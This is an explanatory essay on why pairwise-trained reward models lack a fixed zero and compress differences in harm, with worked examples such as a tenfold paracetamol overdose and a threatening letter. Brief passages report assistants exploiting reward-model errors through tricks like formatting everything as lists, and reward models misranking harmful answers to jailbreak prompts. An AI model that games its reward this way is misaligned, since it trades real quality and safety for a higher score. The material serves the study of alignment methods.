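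They do prove that, under certain assumptions, an answer with comparison score r has an average predicted rating of at least c·r − ε, where c and ε are constants. This guaranteed minimum rating is useful only if ε is small, because both outputs are bounded in their setting and a large enough ε always makes the statement true.

### Letting labellers reject every answer

Labellers can also supply the zero while they compare. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let them choose one of the answers or reject them all. The option resembles the "neither response is valid" label that Wang and colleagues removed from their data, but Rho and Lee train on it. They give rejection a fixed score of zero, so that the probability of choosing answer i is

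P(i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j))

where the sum covers all the answers on offer and the 1 stands for rejection, since e^0 = 1. Dividing this by the probability of rejection and taking the logarithm gives R_i, so an answer's score is the log-odds that a labeller chooses it over rejecting everything.

If labellers see only G and M, with scores of 2 and −1, the formula predicts that 84% choose G, 4% choose M and 11% reject both. Adding 100 to both scores would reduce the predicted rejections to almost zero, so the data now rule out that shift. If 95% of labellers reject both threatening letters and their scores still differ by 3, the scores must be about −3 and −6, whereas ordinary comparisons had allowed 4 and 1.

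Each prompt gets its own zero point, which a single threshold can't provide. Rho and Lee intend the standard to vary, because people expect more precision from a factual answer than from a story. A score of zero means half of labellers would accept the answer if it were the only one available. That may be good enough for a poem, but a developer would want a much stricter line for answers about medical doses.

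A tempting shortcut is to compare every answer with a fixed one, such as a standard refusal, and set the refusal's score to zero. This also gives each prompt a zero, but the line then means "better than refusing", which is a low bar when a refusal would leave the user in danger. (Methods that learn thresholds on the gap between two answers don't help here, because they set no zero for a single answer.)

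Rho and Lee warn that rebalancing the data shifts the scores relative to the acceptability line. Suppose labellers reject both answers in 10% of cases, and a developer resamples the data until rejections make up half. By their formula, this lowers every score by log 9, or about 2.2. An answer that should score 2 would score −0.2 and fall below the line.

In a test on film-review sentiment, ordinary best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. Withholding answers that scored below a calibrated threshold cut these failures by 70%. The result shows that the reject option carries usable information about acceptability, although judging film reviews is very different from judging medical safety.

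### Do pairwise scores already match absolute ratings?

Touvron and colleagues have the best evidence that comparisons may be enough in practice. They collected test prompts for helpfulness and safety and asked three people to rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 7. The reward models' scores were well calibrated with these ratings overall. Touvron and colleagues concluded that the reward could be used as a measure of single answers, "despite being trained with a Pairwise Ranking Loss".

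This counts in favour of pairwise scores, and it suggests that the network's shared weights had put different prompts on roughly the same scale. The helpfulness result is clearer evidence, because the safety model was also trained on safe and unsafe labels.

But the check plots the average score at each rating, and averages can hide large shifts between prompts. Suppose an answer's score equals its rating, plus 3 on half of the prompts and minus 3 on the other half. If each rating is equally common in both halves, the average score at each rating equals the rating, and the plot is a straight line. Yet an answer rated 2 on one prompt can score 5 while an answer rated 6 on another scores 3, so no single threshold can accept the better answer and reject the worse one.

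The plot also shows a band of one standard deviation around the average. A wide band would mean that scores vary a lot among answers with the same rating, but it wouldn't show whether the variation comes from shifts between prompts or ordinary errors within them. A better test would be to count the errors at a fixed threshold separately for each type of prompt.

Meta used the check to justify tracking the average reward of successive versions of its assistant, and an average over many prompts suits that purpose. Blocking the overdose, however, depends on the score of one answer to one prompt. The 0.15 threshold tests that use more directly. At that threshold, Meta's safety model missed 45 of every 100 unsafe answers, even though its average scores tracked the ratings well.

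## Why can a catastrophic answer and a mild slip get similar gaps?

The distances between scores may be wrong even when the acceptability line is well placed. A reward model may place C, the tenfold overdose, only slightly further below G than it places M, the rambling answer.

A catastrophic answer and a mild slip can get similar gaps for two reasons. First, the labels don't record how much harm an answer would do, so even a perfectly fitted gap measures only how many labellers agree. Second, the sigmoid saturates, so training widens a gap very slowly once the order is clear. Longer training can offset saturation, but it can't add information about harm to the labels.

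### A gap measures agreement

When a fraction p of labellers prefer G to M, the gap Δ that minimizes the average loss is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), as with the 82-to-18 split earlier. This is because the derivative of the average loss is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero only where σ(Δ) = p. If 99% of labellers prefer G to M, the best gap is log 99, or about 4.6. If 99% prefer G to C, the best gap is also about 4.6, because the formula depends on the answers only through p.

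*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this for whole datasets. It splits the expected loss into a constant and an average KL divergence between the labellers' actual preference probabilities and those the scores predict. If some set of scores can reproduce all the actual probabilities, the best fit reproduces them for essentially every pair that labellers compare. Otherwise, the best fit gives the closest probabilities that a Bradley–Terry model can express, with more frequent pairs weighted more heavily.

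Careless answers from labellers limit the gap that even a grave harm can produce. If labellers answer at random on 1% of comparisons, agreement can't exceed 99.5% and the gap can't exceed 5.3, however terrible the worse answer is. At the 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, the maximum gap would be 2.9. Without careless answers, a grave harm could still stand out through near-unanimous agreement, since 99.9% agreement gives a gap of 6.9 and 99.99% gives 9.2.

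Such high agreement is also hard to measure. If 99.9% of labelers would prefer the same answer, a developer would need about a thousand labels on that pair to expect one dissenting vote, and most pairs in a preference dataset get only a few.

### Harms that labellers miss

Suppose the overdose answer copies G word for word except for an extra zero in the dose. If 40% of labellers check the dose and choose G, while the other 60% notice no difference and guess, G wins 70% of the comparisons, which gives a gap of 0.85. Another answer gives the right dose but misspells "paracetamol" in its first line, and 95% of labellers prefer G to it, which gives a gap of 2.9. The typo therefore lowers the reward more than three times as much as the overdose.

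*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* puts this into a formula:

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is how much better one answer would seem to a labeller who had taken in everything relevant. Attention multiplies this difference and is near zero when the relevant facts are hard to spot. The default covers habits such as favouring the longer answer or the one shown first. Leaving the default aside, a true difference of 100 with attention of 0.01 gives log-odds of 1, while a true difference of 1 with attention of 3 gives log-odds of 3.

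An even split can therefore mean that a comparison is "hard because close" or "hard because hidden", in the paper's terms. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss produces a small gap in both cases. More labels of the same kind don't distinguish the two cases, because many combinations of true difference, attention and default produce the same votes. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to identify the better answer with a given reliability.

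Low attention is harmless if it is equally low for every pair, since it then shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. Uneven attention can distort the gaps and even rank the answers in the wrong order. In one version of the paper's example, 60% of labellers prefer the best of three answers to the middle one, 60% prefer the best to the worst, and 88% prefer the middle one to the worst. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives the best answer about 0.98, the middle one 1.11 and the worst 0. The middle answer scores highest because labellers could easily see that it was better than the worst one.

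Real votes show a small effect of the kind this theory predicts. The paper analysed 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena and found that even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with about 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer takes more effort. But pooling votes from different people and prompts can create the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that limited attention is the cause.

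### Labellers who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. They imagine an assistant for college applicants that learns from its users' comparisons. Most users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

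In the grant example, suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 100 points. Mentioning it then helps by 19.2 points on average. The comparisons still favour leaving it out by a gap of log(80/20), or about 1.4, and the gap would be the same if the minority gained 10,000 points.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and scores that can take any value. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates the result and notes that the identity already appears in Zermelo's work on the model.

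The Borda count limits how much a catastrophe can lower an answer's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the answer's average percentile across labellers' individual rankings. If a labeller considers C the worst of a hundred possible answers, C ranks last whether it would kill the child or only cause a stomach ache. This compression happens in the labellers' choices, before any loss function is applied. It isn't always a drawback, because a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a small group with very strong views decide the outcome.

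Under mild conditions, the fit ranks answers by their average benefit if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every answer. But in general, no method is guaranteed to recover that ranking from comparisons, no matter how many it has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of labeller, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

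Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on harmful answers. They trained the models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which labellers judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The models then scored pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into complying with a harmful request. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of prompts. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the model trained on both, because mixing the two standards let helpfulness outweigh harm on some prompts.

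The team then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and ranked answers by the low end of the range. This cut the failure rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The comparisons therefore contained some information about the conflict that a single score per answer had hidden.

### Trained gaps follow agreement only loosely

The gaps discussed so far assume unlimited data and a perfect fit. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained reward models give smaller gaps to pairs on which labellers disagree, using two datasets with several labellers per pair. In 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, labellers disagreed about the winner and at least one expressed more than a slight preference. Most disagreements came from things like length, format or an ambiguous prompt rather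 than mistakes.

The Bradley–Terry models predicted about as strong a preference on these divided pairs as on pairs where labellers agreed. One reason is that developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote. If three of four labellers prefer G, the ideal gap is the log-odds, log 3, or about 1.1. A majority vote turns this into a unanimous preference, for which the ideal gap is infinite.

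Training on every label instead of the majority vote made the models less confident. On pairs from the first dataset where labellers agreed, the average predicted preference fell from 79% to 67%. But these models still gave similar gaps to pairs that labellers agreed on and pairs that divided them. The log-odds formula therefore describes the target of training, and a real reward model's gaps can differ noticeably from it.

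### The training signal fades

Saturation would occur even if every label were correct. For a pair whose preferred answer leads by Δ, the loss is log(1 + e^(−Δ)), and its derivative with respect to Δ is

−e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = −(1 − σ(Δ))

The gradient weight, 1 − σ(Δ), sets how strongly training on the pair pushes the two scores apart. It equals the probability the model currently gives to the wrong answer being preferred.

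| Gap Δ | Gradient weight 1 − σ(Δ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

At a gap of 5, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is about one seventy-fifth as large as it is for a tied pair. Widening the gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007, whereas widening it from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.38, about 57 times as much.

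This is sensible if the aim is to rank answers. A pair in the wrong order with a gap of −5 has a gradient weight of 0.993, so training concentrates on the mistakes. But if M and C are both 5 points below G, each is already ranked correctly against G, and moving C further down would barely reduce the loss.

### Gaps grow with the logarithm of training time

If every labeller prefers G to C, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap is optimal. The final gap is then whatever size it has reached when training stops.

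Treat the gap as a free number that starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the gradient weight:

dΔ/dt = 1 − σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

The solution satisfies Δ + e^Δ = 1 + t. When t is large, e^Δ is much larger than Δ, so Δ is close to log t. In these units, the gap reaches 3 after 22 steps, 5 after 152 and 10 after about 22,000. Going from 5 to 10 takes more than 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5.

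The equation has no term for harm. If every labeller prefers G to both the mild slip M and the catastrophic answer C, and both pairs appear equally often, the two gaps are identical throughout training. Both are small if training stops early and grow as it continues.

Regularisation doesn't separate M and C either. Suppose the developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)Δ² to the loss for each pair. The gap Δ stops growing where 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ, which is at 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. M and C stop at the same distance below G, and λ sets that distance.

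Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a version of this for models whose output is a weighted sum of features, trained on data that some set of weights can classify without error. A linear reward model fits this setting if the difference between two answers' features is treated as the input. Under plain gradient descent, the weights grow like log t and the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps. Other optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, can lead to different weights, so the theorem is only a guide to large reward models.

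Gaps in trained models can be far too large to measure how often labellers agree. Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using features from a frozen language model. The average gaps ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Read as log-odds, a gap of 8.8 would mean that labellers agree more than 99.98% of the time, whereas the researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed on 73% of comparisons. Larger gaps also didn't reliably mean more accurate models. The model with an average gap of 8.8 ranked 78.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for one with an average gap of 10.8.

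### How shared features set the size of a gap

A real network can't adjust each gap independently, because the same weights score every answer. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends on both the gradient weight and the distance between the network's representations of the two answers. A representation is the list of numbers into which the network converts a text before scoring it.

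Suppose training on a single pair of answers adjusts only the final layer, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in an answer's representation. If the two representations are a distance d apart, each step widens the reward gap Δ by an amount proportional to d² · (1 − σ(Δ)). Late in training, after t steps, the gap is close to log(d²t). A pair whose representations are ten times as far apart therefore ends up with a gap larger by about log 100, or 4.6, after the same number of steps, even if labellers are equally unanimous about both pairs.

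Xie and colleagues confirmed that, among pairs with nearly the same gap, those with more distant representations received larger updates. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the weakest updates, while the representations in safety pairs were much further apart.

This bias can make reward gaps track severity better or worse. A refusal is very different from detailed instructions for a crime, so that pair would tend to get a wide gap. But the overdose that differs from G by a single zero probably has nearly the same representation as G, while the rambling M is further away, so M could end up scored further below G than the overdose is. Xie and colleagues reduce the bias by dividing each pair's loss by its representation distance, relative to a running average. This raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs by more than five percentage points in some settings,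 but the updates then depend on ranking errors and still don't account for harm.

Labels also determine which features get any weight. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, had a language model rate answers on ten safety rules, such as the prevention of discrimination. They found that rules with widely spread ratings predicted people's choices poorly. They also proved that a rule whose ratings are close to uniformly random gets almost no gradient from the Bradley–Terry loss, so a weight that starts near zero stays there. A rule therefore gains weight by predicting labels, and one that covers a serious but rarely noticed harm could get very little.

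A feature can also get a small weight because another feature already predicts the labels. Take the earlier reward model with weights for brevity and correctness, both now starting at zero. If labellers compare G with M and G with C, but never M with C, brevity alone predicts every label, since only G is brief. When gradient descent has raised the brevity weight to 5, the correctness weight is only about 1.5. M is then 5 points below G, and C is about 6.5 points below. Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that the ratio of these two gaps approaches 1 as training continues.

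### Agreement rises with preference strength

The reply to all this is that agreement and magnitude are related. People are more likely to agree about a large difference than a small one, so gaps should carry some information about size. Meta's results for its Llama 2 reward models support this. Labellers had rated how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta reported how often each model ranked the pairs correctly at each preference strength:

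| Preference strength | Safety model on safety pairs | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Meta also found that labellers agreed more often on the more distinct pairs. If the safety model's predicted probabilities match its accuracy, its typical gaps are roughly 2.8, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.21 from the top row to the bottom, so they carry useful information about magnitude even though the method nominally learns only the order.

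Meta trained these models with a margin loss, which uses the strength ratings, so they aren't a clean test of the plain loss. The trend would probably still appear with the plain loss, since clear differences are easier to learn.

The link between the gap and severity is weakest for the worst answers, where severity matters most. As an answer gets worse, agreement among labellers rises from 55% towards 95%, and the gap grows with it. But once nearly every labeller rejects an answer, making it worse hardly changes the votes. A useless answer and a lethal one may both be past that point, so their gaps can be similar. Agreement also rises only with differences that labellers notice, so an overdose that most of them overlook won't widen the gap much.

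### When chains of comparisons separate C from M

Comparing M with C directly provides another way to separate their rewards. Suppose 99% of labellers prefer G to M and 99% prefer G to C. If nobody compares M with C, both rewards end up 4.6 below G's, and the model predicts that labellers would split evenly between the rambling answer and the overdose.

Now suppose labellers do compare M with C, and 99% prefer M. The gaps from G to M and from M to C add up to 4.6 + 4.6 = 9.2, but the direct comparison of G with C still gives 4.6. No set of scores can match all three comparisons, so the fit is a compromise. With equal numbers of each comparison, M ends up 3.9 below G and C ends up 7.8 below G. If labellers compare M with C only a tenth as often as each of the other pairs, M is 4.0 below G and C is 6.3 below G. Even a few comparisons between bad answers and worse ones can therefore separate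 their scores substantially.

Sun and colleagues note that each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so few datasets contain such chains explicitly. A network can still form a chain through shared features. In the model with weights for brevity and correctness, adding comparisons of M with C makes both weights grow at the same rate if all three comparisons are equally common. C then ends up twice as far below G as M does. The comparisons needn't involve paracetamol or even the same prompt, because any pair in which a long correct answer beats a long incorrect one trains the correctness weight. That weight applies to the overdose only if the network detects that the dose is wrong.

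A chain measures how many distinguishable steps separate two answers, not how much more harmful one is. Suppose an editor polishes a clumsy but correct answer five times, and 90% of labellers prefer each version to the one before. Each step adds log 9, or about 2.2, so the original ends up 11 below the final version, a larger gap than the 7.8 between the overdose answer and G.

Chains can even give the dangerous answer a higher score than the mild slip when labellers miss the danger. Suppose 40% of labellers check the dose in the overdose answer, which copies G except for the extra zero. They choose M over the overdose, but the other 60% choose the overdose because it is brief and well written. G still beats M 99% of the time and beats the overdose 70% of the time. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the fit puts the rambling M 2.2 below G and the overdose, which could kill the child,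 only 1.3 below.

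## When do these limits change the trained assistant?

Sometimes these limits don't change the assistant at all. If a developer uses a single reward and training finds the best possible assistant under the KL penalty, the reward's lack of a fixed zero has no effect, and a modest reward gap between a good answer and a bad one can make the bad one extremely rare.

### The best case

For a given prompt, the assistant gives each answer y a probability π(y). Training tries to maximise the average of r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π₀ is the starting model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this average, so r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)] must be the same number for every answer. Solving for π gives

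π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), which includes a full derivation, notes that this maximum is unique.

Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies both Z and each term e^(r(y)/β) by e^(c(x)/β), so the probabilities stay the same. The best assistant for scores of 2, −1 and −6 is therefore also the best for 102, 99 and 94, and the shift can differ between prompts. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) likewise found in practice that subtracting a reference score for each prompt did not change the results of reinforcement learning.

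The gap does matter. Dividing the formula for a bad answer by the formula for a good one gives

π(bad)/π(good) = [π₀(bad)/π₀(good)] · e^(−Δ/β)

so training cuts the odds of the bad answer by a factor of e^(Δ/β):

| Gap Δ | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.3 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 20 | 10^13 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 6 × 10^34 |

Saturation hardly matters at β = 0.1, because a gap of 3 already makes the bad answer vanishingly rare, but it can matter at β = 1. Suppose the starting model gives G (the correct dose) 60% of the time, M (the rambling answer) 39% and C (the tenfold overdose) 1%. With scores of 2, −1 and −6, the best assistant gives the overdose about 5 times in a million. If saturation had left C with the same score as M, the rate would be about 800 in a million.

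A small β helps only if the reward model ranks the responses correctly. If labellers had missed the extra zero and the overdose had scored 3 points above G, the same factor of 10^13 would favour the overdose.

Developers also often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. Doubling every score then doubles β and produces the same assistant, so the assistant depends on how large the score gaps are relative to each other.

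### Why training stops short of the optimum

Reinforcement learning doesn't compute this optimum. It samples answers, scores them and adjusts the assistant a little at a time. In a simple model where each answer has its own adjustable log-probability and there is no KL penalty, each step changes that number in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the assistant starts with G at 60%, C at 0.01% and M making up the rest. The odds of C against G fall quickly at first, mostly because G's probability is rising. By the time G has reached 99%, with C still at 0.01%, almost every sample gets the same score and the odds fall about 23 times more slowly. The overdose can remain at a low but dangerous rate for a long time. If C scored −1000 instead of −6, its odds would fall about seven times as fast at that point.

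In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. When a reward model's scores vary little across the answers the assistant is likely to give, the assistant improves slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues also note that developers usually stop training after a few passes over the prompts, because with further training the assistant can start to exploit errors in the reward model.

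One experiment trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. One of the reward models ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together. It improved the assistant more slowly than models that ranked only about two-thirds of the assistant's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy on the assistant's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The size of the gaps between scores therefore affects ordinary training, although larger gaps here mean faster learning, not better judgement of harm.

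Even when a reward model scores harm well, reinforcement learning can discard some of that information. GRPO, a common algorithm, rescales the scores within each group of sampled answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that two answers with rewards of 0 and 1 then give the same training signal as two with rewards of 0 and 2.

### Adding safety to helpfulness

Many developers train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and add up their scores. A score gap between two responses that was large enough when one reward model was used alone may be too small in the sum.

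Suppose a user asks for a threatening letter. One answer is the threatening letter, and the other is a firm but lawful one. The safety model scores the lawful letter 3 points higher, while the helpfulness model scores the threatening letter 4 points higher because it does what the user asked. When the scores are added, the threatening letter is 1 point ahead. At β = 0.1, the optimal assistant multiplies the starting model's odds of producing the threatening letter rather than the lawful one by e^10, or about 22,000. This can happen even if each reward model fits its own labels perfectly.

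The problem arises because saturation and labeller agreement set the size of the safety gap, so a much more dangerous letter could have the same gap of 3. The two models' points also measure different things, because each model's scores are in units of its own labellers' noise. Shift invariance isn't the cause, since adding a constant to all of a prompt's safety scores still leaves the threat 1 point ahead.

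The obvious remedy is to give safety more weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, suggests doubling it because harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. The lawful letter then wins by 6 to 4, but a threat with a helpfulness lead of 7 would still beat it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) warns that such weights need careful tuning, especially when the scores' scales differ greatly. Putting the scores on a common scale helps. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026), standardising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores before weighting them raised a measure of the range of good trade-offs from 0.848 to 0.874. But standardising treats a typical difference in safety as equal to a typical difference in helpfulness, however serious the harm.

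Liu and colleagues found that weights can also fail when one goal is much easier than another, because training often improves the easy one whatever the weights are. They recommend a gate, which sets the easier reward to zero unless the more important one reaches a threshold. In their experiments, gating improved the more important goal more than increasing its weight did, though the goals were ones like correct mathematics and short answers, not safety.

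For Bradley–Terry scores, a gate brings back the problem of the missing zero. Suppose the lawful letter passes the safety threshold and has a helpfulness score of −1. The threat fails and gets 0, so it wins. A gate needs a meaningful safety threshold and a penalty lower than any score a safe answer can get. (Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness scores had a similar weakness.)

### Weights from the spread of ratings

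*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* combines many safety scores instead of two. Li and colleagues found that safety rules with widely spread ratings predicted people's choices poorly. Their method, ENCORE, trains a reward model to rate each answer on ten rules and weights each rule in proportion to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly they are spread.

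ENCORE ranked 88.5% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 82.7% for a single Bradley–Terry score trained from the same starting model. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five prompt sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

These results measure ranking, and the weights reflect how well a rule predicts preferences, not how bad it would be to break it. The weights also can't differ much. If ratings took 11 evenly spaced values, the highest possible entropy would be log 11, or about 2.4, and no rule could have more than 3.3 times the weight of another. With ten rules, one rule could have at most 27% of the total weight, so an answer that broke it completely could still win by doing better on the other nine.

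### Transforming scores before adding them

Wang and colleagues transform the scores instead of reweighting them. They start from a case in which adding raw scores gives a poor result. One answer beats a reference answer 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. Another wins 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.4 for both answers (2.2 + 2.2 and −0.2 + 4.6), although only the first is good on both qualities.

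They replace each score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, u is the log of the probability that a labeller prefers the answer to the reference. If the judgements on the two qualities are independent, adding the logs multiplies the probabilities, and the sum measures the chance that the answer is good on both. The first answer gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the second gets 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45, so at β = 1 training favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

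The transformed score is almost linear in the raw score far below the reference and flattens above it. With β = 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the assistant ten times as likely to give that answer if it was trained on raw scores, but only 1% more likely if it was trained on transformed scores.

The transformation can rank the lawful letter above the threat when the raw sum does not. Suppose the lawful letter's scores, measured from the references, are 1 for safety and −1 for helpfulness, while the threat's are −2 and 3. The threat has the higher raw sum, 1 to 0, but the lawful letter has the higher transformed sum, −1.63 to −2.18.

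But this result depends on the references. If both helpfulness scores were 1 point lower, the gaps would still be 3 and 4, but the transformed sums would be −2.44 for the lawful letter and −2.25 for the threat, so the threat would win. The method treats unhelpfulness and harm as equally serious failures. It also doesn't recover differences in severity, because an overdose that scores only slightly below a mild slip before the transformation still scores only slightly below it afterward.

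Shift invariance also matters here because adding a constant to the raw scores changes how much the sigmoid compresses them. The result therefore depends on a constant that the comparisons don't determine. Wang and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the reference score. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's answers fall below. When they instead used zero for every prompt, the assistant did worse than with raw scores.

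In the experiments, training on the transformed scores worked better than training on the raw ones at every level of KL divergence, for helpfulness alone and for harmlessness alone. It also beat the best weighted sum when the assistant had to improve on both. The assistant trained this way used fewer tricks, such as formatting everything as a list or telling users to see a therapist. These are good results, but other language models judged the answers, and the tests measured how often an answer beat the starting model's, not how harmful the worst answers were.

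### A small chance of catastrophe

An assistant may be uncertain whether its answer will be correct. Suppose it can either state the paracetamol dose from memory or tell the parent to read the dose off the bottle. The dose from memory is right 99% of the time and a tenfold overdose 1% of the time. The correct dose scores 2, and the advice to read the bottle scores 1.

If the overdose scores −5, answering from memory averages 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.93, so training favours it over the bottle. If the overdose scores −1000, the average is 1.98 − 10 = −8.02, and training favours the bottle. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. The two options have equal average scores when the overdose scores −98.

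A Bradley–Terry model is very unlikely to produce such a score, which would put the overdose 100 points below the correct dose. The gap for an isolated pair grows with the logarithm of training time, so reaching 100 would take more than 10^43 steps in the units used earlier. If the gap instead reflected how often raters agree, a gap of 100 would mean about one dissenting vote in 10^43.

The KL formula doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that training can adjust the probabilities of the correct answer and the overdose independently. An assistant that can't tell which dose is correct can't lower the probability of only the wrong one. It has to choose how to act under uncertainty, and the sizes of the scores determine which choice training favors.

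### One network for every prompt

The formula also assumes that training can improve the responses to each prompt separately. A real assistant uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that helps on some prompts can hurt on others.

Suppose an update makes ten rambling answers concise, which raises the reward for each by 3 points, but also changes one correct dose to an overdose, which lowers the reward for that answer from 2 to −6. The total reward rises by 22, so training favours the update. If the overdose scored −1000 instead, the total would fall by 972.

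Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that data recording only the winner of each pair can't settle trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one assistant is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a style prompt. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical prompt and the other cares more about the style prompt. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method must choose the same assistant for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong assistant.

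They also work out which changes to a reward are harmless. If a developer's preferences between assistants satisfy the standard axioms of expected-utility theory, some reward function represents them, and the best assistant is the one with the highest average reward. Two reward functions represent the same preferences only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a number that may differ from prompt to prompt. The shifts that Bradley–Terry training leaves open are therefore harmless, but squeezing large differences more than small ones can change which assistant is best.

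Such trade-offs appeared when Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The proposed remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and to train score differences to match those amounts. In one test, two assistants differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which assistant they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked the preferred assistant in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for DPO.

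In a full training run with real labels, the two methods did almost equally well at preferring the right answer (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by the stated amount gave 56.7% and 52.8%. The new method did worse on style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. Information about size therefore mostly changed which mistakes the assistant made, as the theory predicts.

### When every candidate is bad

If best-of-N selection must return one of the candidates, the reward model only has to rank them correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this task. But if all the candidates are threatening letters, selection will return one of them even with a perfect ranking, and rejecting them all requires a threshold for what is acceptable.

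The problem grows with the number of candidates, as Rho and Lee's film-review experiment showed. Any reward model scores some bad answers too high, and choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to select those answers.

A fixed line is therefore not enough. Suppose the line is at zero and 95% of answers to hard prompts score below it. The chance that all 32 candidates score below it is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so at least one scores above it 81% of the time. To lower that rate to 5%, the developer has to raise the line to the score that only 0.16% of single answers exceed. Rho and Lee's line rose from 0.26 for 4 candidates to 0.75 for 32.

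The calibrated lines reduced the average quality of the answers only slightly, from 0.486 with plain best of 32 to 0.466. This test used simulated labellers with the same kind of noise that the reward model assumes, so real labels would probably give a less accurate line.

### Should the reward model measure severity?

Whitfill and Slocum think the reward should measure how much each improvement is worth. Others use the reward only for ordinary quality and enforce prohibitions separately.

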